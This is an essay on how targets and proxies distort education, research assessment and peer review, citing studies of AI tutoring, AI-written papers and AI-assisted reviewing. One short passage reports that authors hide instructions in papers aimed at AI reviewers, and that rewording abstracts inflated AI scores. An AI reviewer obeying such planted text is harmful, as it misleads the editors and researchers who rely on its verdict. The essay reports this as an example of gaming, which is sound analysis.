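Many accountability systems counted the pupils who passed but did not measure how much each pupil had progressed. If the pass mark is 60, a teacher who raises a pupil from 20 to 50 adds nothing to the school's rating, despite achieving far more than one who adds a pass by raising a pupil from 57 to 61.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this effect in Chicago after the city's 1996 reforms and again after No Child Left Behind. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among those furthest behind. Jacob had found that Chicago's weaker schools gained more than its stronger ones. The two findings are compatible, since a weak school can improve a lot by helping pupils close to passing.

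Teachers in Chicago also moved time away from science and social studies, which carried lower stakes. Schools placed more pupils in special education and held more back before they reached the tested grades. These choices could have hurt pupils even if every maths score was accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort, and a second maths test would not detect it.

### Why did pressure help some Texas pupils and harm others?

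In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues looked at students' later lives rather than their scores on a second test. They followed 887,713 Texas students who started high school between 1995 and 1999, and looked at whether they went to college and what they earned at about age 25. No school received a reward for either outcome.

Texas rated each high school by its lowest pass rate in any subject, whether among all pupils or within any sizeable ethnic or low-income group. The lowest rate was nearly always in maths. To avoid the "Low Performing" label, a school needed this rate to be at least 25% in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points every year to 50% in 2000. The higher "Recognized" rating required 70% at first and 80% later.

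Because the thresholds rose, a school expected to have a pass rate of about 37% was fairly safe in 1995 but in danger by 1998, when it needed 40%, even if its intake had stayed the same. Deming and colleagues estimated each school's risk from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, then compared year groups under pressure with safe year groups in the same school.

Almost all the clear effects were on students who had failed a maths or reading exam in eighth grade, before they started high school:

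| Outcome for students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tenth-grade maths exam on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Maths courses passed, out of four | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
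| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Earnings at about 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 10% of these students attended a four-year college and 5% earned a degree, so a change of one or two percentage points is substantial. They earned about $14,000 a year on average, so the gain was roughly 2% and the loss roughly 5%.

The difference depended on the easiest way for each school to get the rating it wanted. Schools at risk of the lowest rating had about 212 students in a year group, and on average 44% of them had failed eighth-grade maths. That is more than 90 students, far too many to keep out of the results, so the school had to teach them. Some of these schools seem to have assigned extra teachers to remedial classes. Students passed more maths courses, including some beyond the level of the exam.

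Schools close to the higher rating were smaller and better off, with about 114 students in a year group, of whom perhaps 18 had failed eighth-grade maths. Moving a few of those students into special education could change the rating, because special-education scores didn't count. Special-education students also didn't have to pass the exam to graduate. The share of weak students newly placed in special education more than doubled. More of the weak students may have graduated from high school, but with special-education diplomas, and they passed fewer maths courses. A school that looked only at its pass and graduation rates could have believed it was serving these students well.

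When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special-education status, the harm disappeared. Adjusting for maths courses removed nearly all the gains in degrees and earnings at the other schools. This is good evidence about the causes but not proof, because something else about the students could have affected both their courses and their earnings. The main results held up under several checks. For example, there was almost no effect at schools where one group of pupils would have put the school at risk but was too small to count.

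The study can't establish whether Texas would have been better off without the tests, because it compared schools within the same system and so couldn't detect effects common to all of them. It does establish that a test can do some good even when its scores are inflated. Klein and colleagues found that gains on the Texas state test were several times larger than those on NAEP. Schools probably coached pupils for the test, but some also taught maths that still benefited those pupils years later.

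That complicates the simple version of Goodhart's law. All these schools had the same test and the same kind of target, and the test omitted the same things everywhere. Whether the pressure helped depended on whether a school could raise its pass rate more easily by teaching its weakest students or by removing them from the count. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of a target on a school should find out the easiest way to meet it. (None of this shows whether students became better at weighing evidence or making decisions. People can earn more because they know more algebra.)

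### What happens when a machine can do the homework?

A coached pupil still has to answer the questions, but with homework, AI can do even that for them. Suppose a history teacher asks students why the First World War began. To write a good answer without AI, a student has to read several accounts, notice where they disagree, decide which causes mattered most and defend the choice. The teacher doesn't see this work, so the essay serves as a proxy for it. It used to be a fairly good proxy because most students couldn't easily produce an essay without doing at least some of the thinking.

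A student can now get a competent essay from AI in seconds. The teacher's mark may still assess the essay accurately, but it no longer provides much evidence about the student. Stricter marking won't solve this, because a capable AI can meet stricter criteria too. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart, because the student has improved the mark without going through the process that made it informative.

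Students learn to weigh one cause against another by writing essays, so they also lose practice when AI writes for them. Teachers would have reason to worry about this even if marks didn't matter. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* acknowledges the common fear that AI will let students bypass the effort that deeper learning requires.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics at a large high school in Turkey. The experiment, in the autumn of 2023, involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade. It covered four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised problems on material they had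 already met in class, then took an exam without AI.

The researchers assigned the classes to three groups. One practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat program much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, with added safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, teachers contributed to GPT Tutor's instructions, and it offered hints instead of just giving answers.

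Setting the textbook group's average at 100, the results were roughly as follows:

| Group | Practice, with any AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | Close to 100 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it then did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues think these students used it as a "crutch", getting answers from it without working out how to solve the problems. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

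Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but about the same in the exam. The safeguards prevented damage to learning, but the higher practice scores reflected the program's help and very little extra learning. A teacher who compared the groups by their practice work would have ranked the textbook group last, even though it did about as well as the GPT Tutor group in the exam and better than the GPT Base group.

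The experiment covered one school and a handful of sessions, and it used a model that is now several generations old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which might help students who ask for explanations but not those who copy. Given more time, students might also have learned that copying was hurting their grades and changed how they used the program. The experiment's great strength is that it took the AI away before testing, which many studies of AI and learning don't do. But it measured only whether students could solve mathematics problems on their own, which is just part of judgement.

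### The tutoring trials of 2026

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most encouraging trial, in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. In half the classes, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, designed to lead pupils through a problem, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons, although their teachers had received the same training.

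Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more on a maths test designed by an outside organisation. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where a year's progress on this scale is small. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so it might be tiny or very large.

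Stronger pupils benefited more, gaining an extra 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in their starting score. If the relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil who started one below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI note that educational technology often widens gaps in this way, and suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some pupils back.

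The lessons differed a lot from a student using a chatbot alone. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work afterwards. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations by volume. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. It behaved more like GPT Tutor than GPT Base, but the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effect of the lesson structure, because the other classes had neither. A comparison group that did the same paired work from printed worksheets would have helped. Google makes Gemini and helped to run the trial, although the researchers registered their plans in advance. The AEA RCT Registry entry lists the data as not publicly available.

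Philip Oreopoulos and Chloe Low's *One Click Away* (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor. It reports small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor, but pupils seldom used the tutor, so it couldn't do much harm or good. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) covered the courses of 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

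| Trial | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Teacher-led maths lessons, Sierra Leone | +0.258 standard deviations on a maths test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with a tutor, Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Courses with an AI tutor, US university | −0.37 standard deviations in final grades |

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable. A specially designed maths test and a course grade measure different things, and the students differed in age, country and the quality of their ordinary teaching. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a competent tutor can add more there than at an American university. The Turkish experiment offers some support for the conclusion that AI helps when teachers direct its use and harms when students use it alone, but three trials that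 differ in so many ways can't establish it.

These headline results are all scores or grades, so they don't show what happened to students' judgement. Google's analysis of the conversations comes closest, because a pupil who tries to understand a problem is doing more than collecting answers. But it covers only how pupils behaved while using the tutor, so it doesn't show what they could decide without it.

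Some smaller studies have looked beyond scores. *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee teachers who prepared for class with AI to those who prepared by reading. The reading group designed better lessons, according to a scoring rubric. The AI group had a more positive attitude to learning, but there was only a marginal effect on awareness of critical thinking. Awareness is a weak substitute for the ability, since people can feel more critical without getting better at spotting a bad argument. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI could support students' ability to manage their own work when the rules barred it from supplying answers and kept attention on strategy and reflection.

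*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found that the effects of AI did not differ significantly with how researchers measured learning or how long the teaching lasted. This is weak evidence that the gains are not an artefact of the tests. But in Turkey the results depended on whether students still had the AI when they took the test, and an average across different types of test could easily hide that difference.

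A better test of judgement would take place some months after the course, without AI, and give students a question with conflicting evidence and no standard answer. They would choose what to believe and explain in person what would change their minds. Examiners who didn't know which students had used AI during the course could compare the groups. This would be slow and expensive, and the examiners would often disagree, which probably explains why most trials use a maths test.

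### Can a machine mark the essay?

Essays survived in mass testing partly because human markers could reward qualities that multiple-choice questions can't measure, such as an original argument. But human marking is slow and costly, and people tried to automate it long before chatbots. In the 1960s the American educational psychologist Ellis Page built a program that predicted teachers' marks from features a computer could count, such as essay length. Page was open that these features were stand-ins for the qualities teachers cared about. Longer essays tend to be better because students who know more usually have more to write.

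Later programs added measures of vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and organisation. In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine of them on thousands of pieces of writing by American school pupils. The programs' scores agreed with human scores about as closely as two human markers agreed with each other. Les Perelman, who used to direct undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the comparison, partly because many of the pieces were only about a paragraph long.

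Perelman and a group of students also built the BABEL Generator, which takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks, though an attentive human marker would have seen within a sentence or two that the essays meant nothing.

Both results can be right. The 2012 comparison used pieces that pupils had written in the ordinary way, and in those, length and vocabulary go along with good thinking. BABEL's essays were long and used advanced vocabulary, but they were nonsense. Few students would submit nonsense, but a school under pressure could raise scores by teaching pupils to write longer essays with grander words, without improving their arguments. A human marker with two minutes for each essay may also rely on length and a confident tone, and a program trained to match that person's marks will learn to do the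 same.

Some American states now use automated scoring in high-stakes tests. Texas introduced it for written answers in its state tests in December 2023. A computer scores every answer first, and human markers rescore about a quarter. Massachusetts also uses automated scoring, and in 2025 the state's testing contractor found that about 1,400 essays had the wrong scores. In Lowell, a third-grade teacher had read her pupils' essays over the summer and noticed that some of the marks did not fit the writing. The state had the essays rescored. Schools where nobody had read the essays would have had little reason to question the marks.

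## What has happened in research and its assessment?

Massachusetts found its scoring errors because a teacher had read the essays, but universities often choose between researchers without anyone reading most of their work. If 200 people apply for a lectureship and each has published 30 papers, reading them all at an hour each would take one person more than three years. Committees therefore read a few papers by a few candidates and otherwise rely on how many papers each person has published, how often other researchers cite them and which journals they appeared in.

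### From finding papers to ranking people

Some of these figures began as tools for readers and librarians. In the 1960s the American information scientist Eugene Garfield launched the Science Citation Index, which lets researchers find later papers that cite a given one. To help decide which journals to cover, Garfield used what became the journal impact factor, the average number of citations in a year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years. Committees later began to judge individual articles and their authors by the journal's impact factor.

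A journal's average number of citations per article is a poor guide to any single article because citations are so uneven. If 99 of a journal's 100 articles get 5 citations each and one gets 500, the average is about 10, twice what almost every article received.

In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index for individual researchers. It is the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 20, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 3. A researcher whose only paper has 10,000 citations has an h-index of 1. The index can't fall, so it favours people with longer careers.

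Porter's explanation for why officials like numbers also applies to research assessment. A rejected candidate can dispute a committee's opinion of a book much more easily than a citation count.

### Do citations track quality?

The best evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades the research of British universities every several years and guides the distribution of about £2 billion of public money a year. Experts score each piece of work from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. The information scientist Mike Thelwall and colleagues compared provisional scores for 87,739 articles from the 2021 round with citation counts, adjusted for field and year, before officials destroyed the individual scores.

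A 2023 study found that citation counts correlated positively with experts' ratings of article quality in every field, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.5. It was generally stronger in medicine and the physical sciences than in the arts and humanities. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 means that experts prefer the more cited of two articles about two times in three. At 0.1, they prefer it 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No field had a number of citations above which every article was excellent.

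Some REF panels could see citation data, which could have raised the correlation. But experts also disagree with one another, which would have lowered it, since no measure could match their scores perfectly. Errors partly cancel out over hundreds of papers, so citations are probably a better guide to a large department than to a single job applicant.

### When careers depend on the count

Italy provides some of the clearest evidence of gaming. From 2011, new regulations made promotion in many fields depend on meeting thresholds for publications and citations. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found an unusual rise in the share of citations to Italian papers that came from other Italian papers. They think the most likely explanation is that researchers cited themselves and their friends more. Italian scientists could have begun working together more closely for other reasons, but the timing and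 the contrast with similar countries make that less plausible.

The evidence from an older example, in Australia, is much weaker. In the 1990s the country began to distribute some research funding according to how many papers universities published. In 2003 Linda Butler reported that output had risen fastest in less cited journals and that Australia's relative citation impact had fallen. People cited her findings for years as proof that paying for papers produces worse papers. But in 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalysed the case and concluded that Australia's impact had improved.

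Outright fraud is easier to establish. Businesses called paper mills sell authorship of fabricated or worthless papers to people who need publications. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, most of them published by Hindawi. That is a tiny fraction of the millions of papers published each year, but it doesn't include fraud that nobody has caught.

### More papers, and prose that reveals less

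Writing used to limit how many papers a researcher could produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when AI made writing easier. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) dating from January 2018 to June 2024. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

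To recognise AI-assisted writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, then compared the words in the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract sufficiently resembled the rewritten ones. Adopters' output then rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not adopted AI. The gains ranged from 23.7% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, so AI seems to have removed a handicap in writing English that had little to do with the quality of the science.

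The researchers also scored how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later was published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

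This resembles what happened to the history essay. Sophisticated prose used to be weak evidence that an author had spent a long time on the work, but now anyone can produce such prose with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer learn much from the writing will rely instead on the author's reputation and university. That would take away some of what researchers outside the English-speaking world had just gained.

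The study has weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish cause. Someone having a productive year posts more papers and has more chances to set off the detector, which would make AI look responsible for the extra output. Many preprints had only a few months to be published. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, whatever the quality of the research. All the data predate current models, which write much better than GPT-3.5.

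### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. Most of these were older methods, such as neural networks for analysing data. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

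Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI led their first project after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. A committee that hired by counting papers and citations would therefore have heavily favoured AI users.

Some of that advantage could come from how the researchers sorted people. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, someone who publishes ten papers a year is much more likely to have an AI paper than someone who publishes one. The AI group would therefore contain more prolific scientists even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, which weakens this explanation, but they accept that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

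To measure the range of topics, they used a model that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, so researchers may have been working on similar things without building on each other's results.

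The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which science as a whole has shrunk. So few papers use AI that it could hardly have shrunk science that much directly. The shared vocabulary of AI methods might also make papers look more alike than their subjects are. Still, Hao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that researchers used AI disproportionately where there was plenty of data. Questions about how something first arose, for which little data may survive, would then get less attention, much as history lost time to maths in Chicago's schools.

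AI papers also had fewer junior authors, with an average of 1.99 who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. If this reflects fewer training places, it is an early example of the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues fear.

Other studies point to more variety. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and cited slightly newer and less famous work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with both greater novelty and more citations, especially where researchers adapt the technology to their field instead of using it unchanged. These results are compatible with Hao's, because scientists could each read more widely and write more novel papers while still crowding into the same few areas.

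AI may also be affecting which results get published. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share reporting only statistically significant results had been falling, probably because of reforms such as preregistration. It rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and more so in medicine, where scientists use AI more. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The rise matters because findings that a drug does nothing are useful to patients, even though they tend to attract few citations.

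### Who is reviewing the papers?

Peer review is the stage where somebody is supposed to read the work, but machine learning conferences are struggling to find enough reviewers. Submissions to ICML, one of the largest, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Many reviewers now use AI.

In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and imitations written by an AI, then applied it to samples of later reviews. It classified these shares as AI-generated:

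| Year | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The near-zero figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human-written reviews for AI-generated ones. But it was trained on imitations from only one AI, and it probably misses AI-generated reviews that people edited. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

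A reviewer might still read a paper, reach a verdict and have AI write it up. In 2026, ICML tried to separate judging a paper from writing the review. Its permissive policy allowed reviewers to use AI to help them understand a paper and polish their own text, but banned "delegation of judgement and critique". A stricter policy banned AI altogether.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the two policies. Among papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy, the organisers moved 1,686 at random to the strict one and kept 15,191 under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The senior researchers overseeing the reviews also rated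 them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the trial compared rules and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the total ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in ways the policy prohibited. When the organisers randomly assigned individual reviewers to a policy, Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The rule therefore changed only about one review in eight. Even if AI had a large effect on those reviews, the averages would barely have changed.

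ICML also hid markers in papers. These would show up in a review if someone had fed the paper to an AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference had rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers it caught breaking the rules.

Some authors have, for their own benefit, hidden instructions in their papers to any AI that might review them. This is a pure case of adversarial Goodhart, because the instructions add nothing to the research. They work only if the reviewer has left the verdict to an AI.

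### Reviews that find errors but can't weigh them

AAAI, another large conference, used AI openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave each of 22,977 papers one review labelled as AI-generated, alongside the human reviews. The system checked each paper in stages, could run code to test the mathematics, and then criticised its own draft review. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

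The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, which rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points that nobody had considered (0.61). They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38) and making technical errors (0.22). In written comments, respondents complained that the AI was poor at identifying which problems were important. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

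Answering was voluntary, and people can like a review that is wrong about the paper. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between checking and judgement quite closely, since the system was good at listing considerations and weaker at deciding how much each mattered. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said it had changed their evaluation, so there was little sign that it had displaced their judgement.

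Human reviewers could use help. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper. AI can also criticise the review instead of the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR in which an AI commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and reviewers were free to ignore the comments. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, which became longer and were judged more informative in blind comparisons. This use seems less worrying, perhaps because reviewers had to read the paper and form an opinion before the AI became involved.

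### Scoring research with a language model

Citations take years to build up, but a language model can score a paper on the day it appears. Thelwall, who has run many of the tests of such scoring, gives ChatGPT the REF reviewers' instructions and an article's title and abstract, then asks for a score. The experts' individual scores no longer exist, so he usually compares the result with the average for the department that submitted the article, a method explained in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025).

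ChatGPT's scores matched these averages better than long-term citation rates did in most fields, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). But the match varies widely between fields. In an early study by Thelwall and Yaghi, the correlation was 0.78 in psychology, 0.08 in philosophy and slightly negative in clinical medicine. The scores are usually wrong because ChatGPT gives most articles 3*, but the order in which it ranks them is useful, especially after averaging several attempts.

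ChatGPT does better with the statements that departments write about their research environment. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) found that the correlation between its scores and those of experts was above 0.6 in 27 of 34 fields. They still doubted that anyone would consider this close enough to hand the task over to ChatGPT completely.

Oddly, ChatGPT's scores for articles match the experts better when it sees only the title and abstract than when it sees the full text. A human expert who judged papers better without reading them would arouse suspicion. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for features unrelated to quality that ChatGPT might be rewarding. This table gives the correlation between the average length of an abstract's sentences and the score for the article, using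 500 articles in each field:

| Field | ChatGPT's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Allied health professions | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Public health | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Agriculture | 0.188 | 0.055 |
| Biological sciences | 0.030 | −0.005 |

In all six fields, ChatGPT's scores rose more with sentence length than the human scores did. These human scores are Thelwall's own estimates, and he is not a specialist in medicine or agriculture. The pattern also appeared in a much larger set of articles, where the human scores were departmental averages. But averaging hides differences between articles in the same department, which weakens the correlation between human scores and sentence length, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether long sentences cause higher scores.

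The articles in these studies date from before ChatGPT, when authors were writing for human readers. If a language model's score decided funding, a university could run several versions of every abstract through the same model and submit the one that scored highest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewording the abstract alone significantly raised AI reviewers' ratings for about 38% of rejected papers. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which assertive claims of novelty generally raised AI scores and cautious ones lowered them, though this varied between models.

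*Review Arcade* (2026) found that ten rounds of AI review and editing significantly increased papers' scores, but the researchers couldn't tell how much the papers had improved. Some of the increase may be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better, up to a point.

The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found suggests that AI scoring could fail in a worse way, even if nobody tries to cheat it. If ChatGPT gives complex prose higher scores, and complex prose in AI-assisted papers now goes with weaker research, a scorer that worked tolerably well on articles from 2021 could now rate weaker papers above stronger ones.

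### Will the REF use AI?

The 2021 REF cost an estimated £471 million to run, so the temptation to use AI is obvious. A report led by Richard Watermeyer found that universities are already using generative AI to prepare for the REF, "if currently, quietly", as he says in the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*. He thinks it could make the exercise cheaper and fairer. The same report found "widespread scepticism" among academics and professionals, according to Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*, and called for national oversight.

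Official policy is more cautious than practice. The organisers of the next round, REF 2029 (2025), describe it as a process of expert review. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help with drafting and modelling, but leaves every decision about quality and selection to people. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, forbids assessors to use generative AI to understand, summarise or evaluate grant applications (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*).

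That could change. UKRI announced in 2026 that it would test AI on old applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. This is an inexpensive and sensible first step, but it has the same limitation as the REF studies, because those applicants didn't know that AI would read their work. It also treats the past decisions as the right answers. In a better trial, UKRI would tell new applicants that AI will score their proposals, then have experts who can't see the scores assess the same proposals.

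### Replacing counts with prose

Researchers had been trying to restore judgement long before ChatGPT. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to use impact factors to judge individual articles or people. Thousands of organisations have signed it. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a July 2022 agreement that commits its members to rely mainly on qualitative judgement and use numbers to support it. Several funders, including UKRI, have also adopted narrative CVs, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of presenting a long list of publications.

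Signing DORA is easier than changing how researchers are assessed. In 2019 Erin McKiernan and colleagues published a study of promotion documents they had gathered from 129 American and Canadian universities several years after DORA. The impact factor appeared in the documents of 40% of the research-intensive universities, and most of the institutions that mentioned it supported its use. Committees may also look up the figures that a narrative CV leaves out. There is little evidence that any of these reforms leads to better appointments or better research, partly because it would take years to collect and partly because people disagree about what better research is.

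The timing was also unlucky, because CoARA's agreement came four months before ChatGPT. Reformers were shifting weight from counts to prose just as AI was about to make prose almost effortless to produce. Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* reports that panellists preparing the next REF are worried about the statements on strategy, people and research environment, which make up 20% of a university's result. A pilot had found only a handful of figures that would be fair to judge universities on. One professor expects AI to produce statements that nobody can tell apart. Auditors can check a publication count in minutes, but Simon Green, who sat on a pilot panel, thinks misrepresentation in the statements would be very hard to prove.

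Interviews may be harder to fake than written applications. UKRI plans to use them for higher-risk awards, so a funder is relying more on talking to people because AI text is so easy to produce. Interviews take time, though, and favour applicants who speak well.

### Experts disagree, and they favour people they know

The case for returning to expert judgement depends on how good that judgement was. In 2021 NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, had two separate committees assess 882 submissions. They disagreed on 23% of them, where random choices would have led to disagreement on about 35%. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Committees agree more easily on which papers are bad than on which of the decent ones to accept.

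Reputation sways reviewers too. In 2021, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper, the only one they tested, to hundreds of reviewers. It was by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. Rejection was recommended by 65% of reviewers who saw only the younger author's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 23% of those who saw Smith's name.

In a 1997 analysis of fellowship applications to Sweden's Medical Research Council, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that a woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score for competence. They also found that applicants with ties to a committee member scored higher than their record explained. A later study of the same council found that women were no longer at a disadvantage, but that ties still helped. Wennerås and Wold could show these biases only because they had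 publication and citation figures to compare with the reviewers' opinions.

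## What happens when professionals decide with an algorithm's score in front of them?

A university hiring committee usually has to look up citation counts itself, but in hospitals, courts and social services, software increasingly shows professionals a number as they make a decision, such as a patient's expected medical costs or a defendant's chance of missing a trial. The professional normally still has the final say.

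The score could do harm in four ways. It may predict something other than what matters. Even if it predicts the right thing, people may start to give that thing too much weight. They may follow the score when they have the information to see it is wrong, because they trust it or because a manager insists. After working with it for long enough, they may become worse at deciding without it. Each harm needs its own evidence, and fixing one may not fix the others. An accurate score, for example, could make the loss of skill worse.

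### When cost stood in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated health problems extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use an algorithm to pick candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million Americans a year.

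Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile. At the automatic cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.
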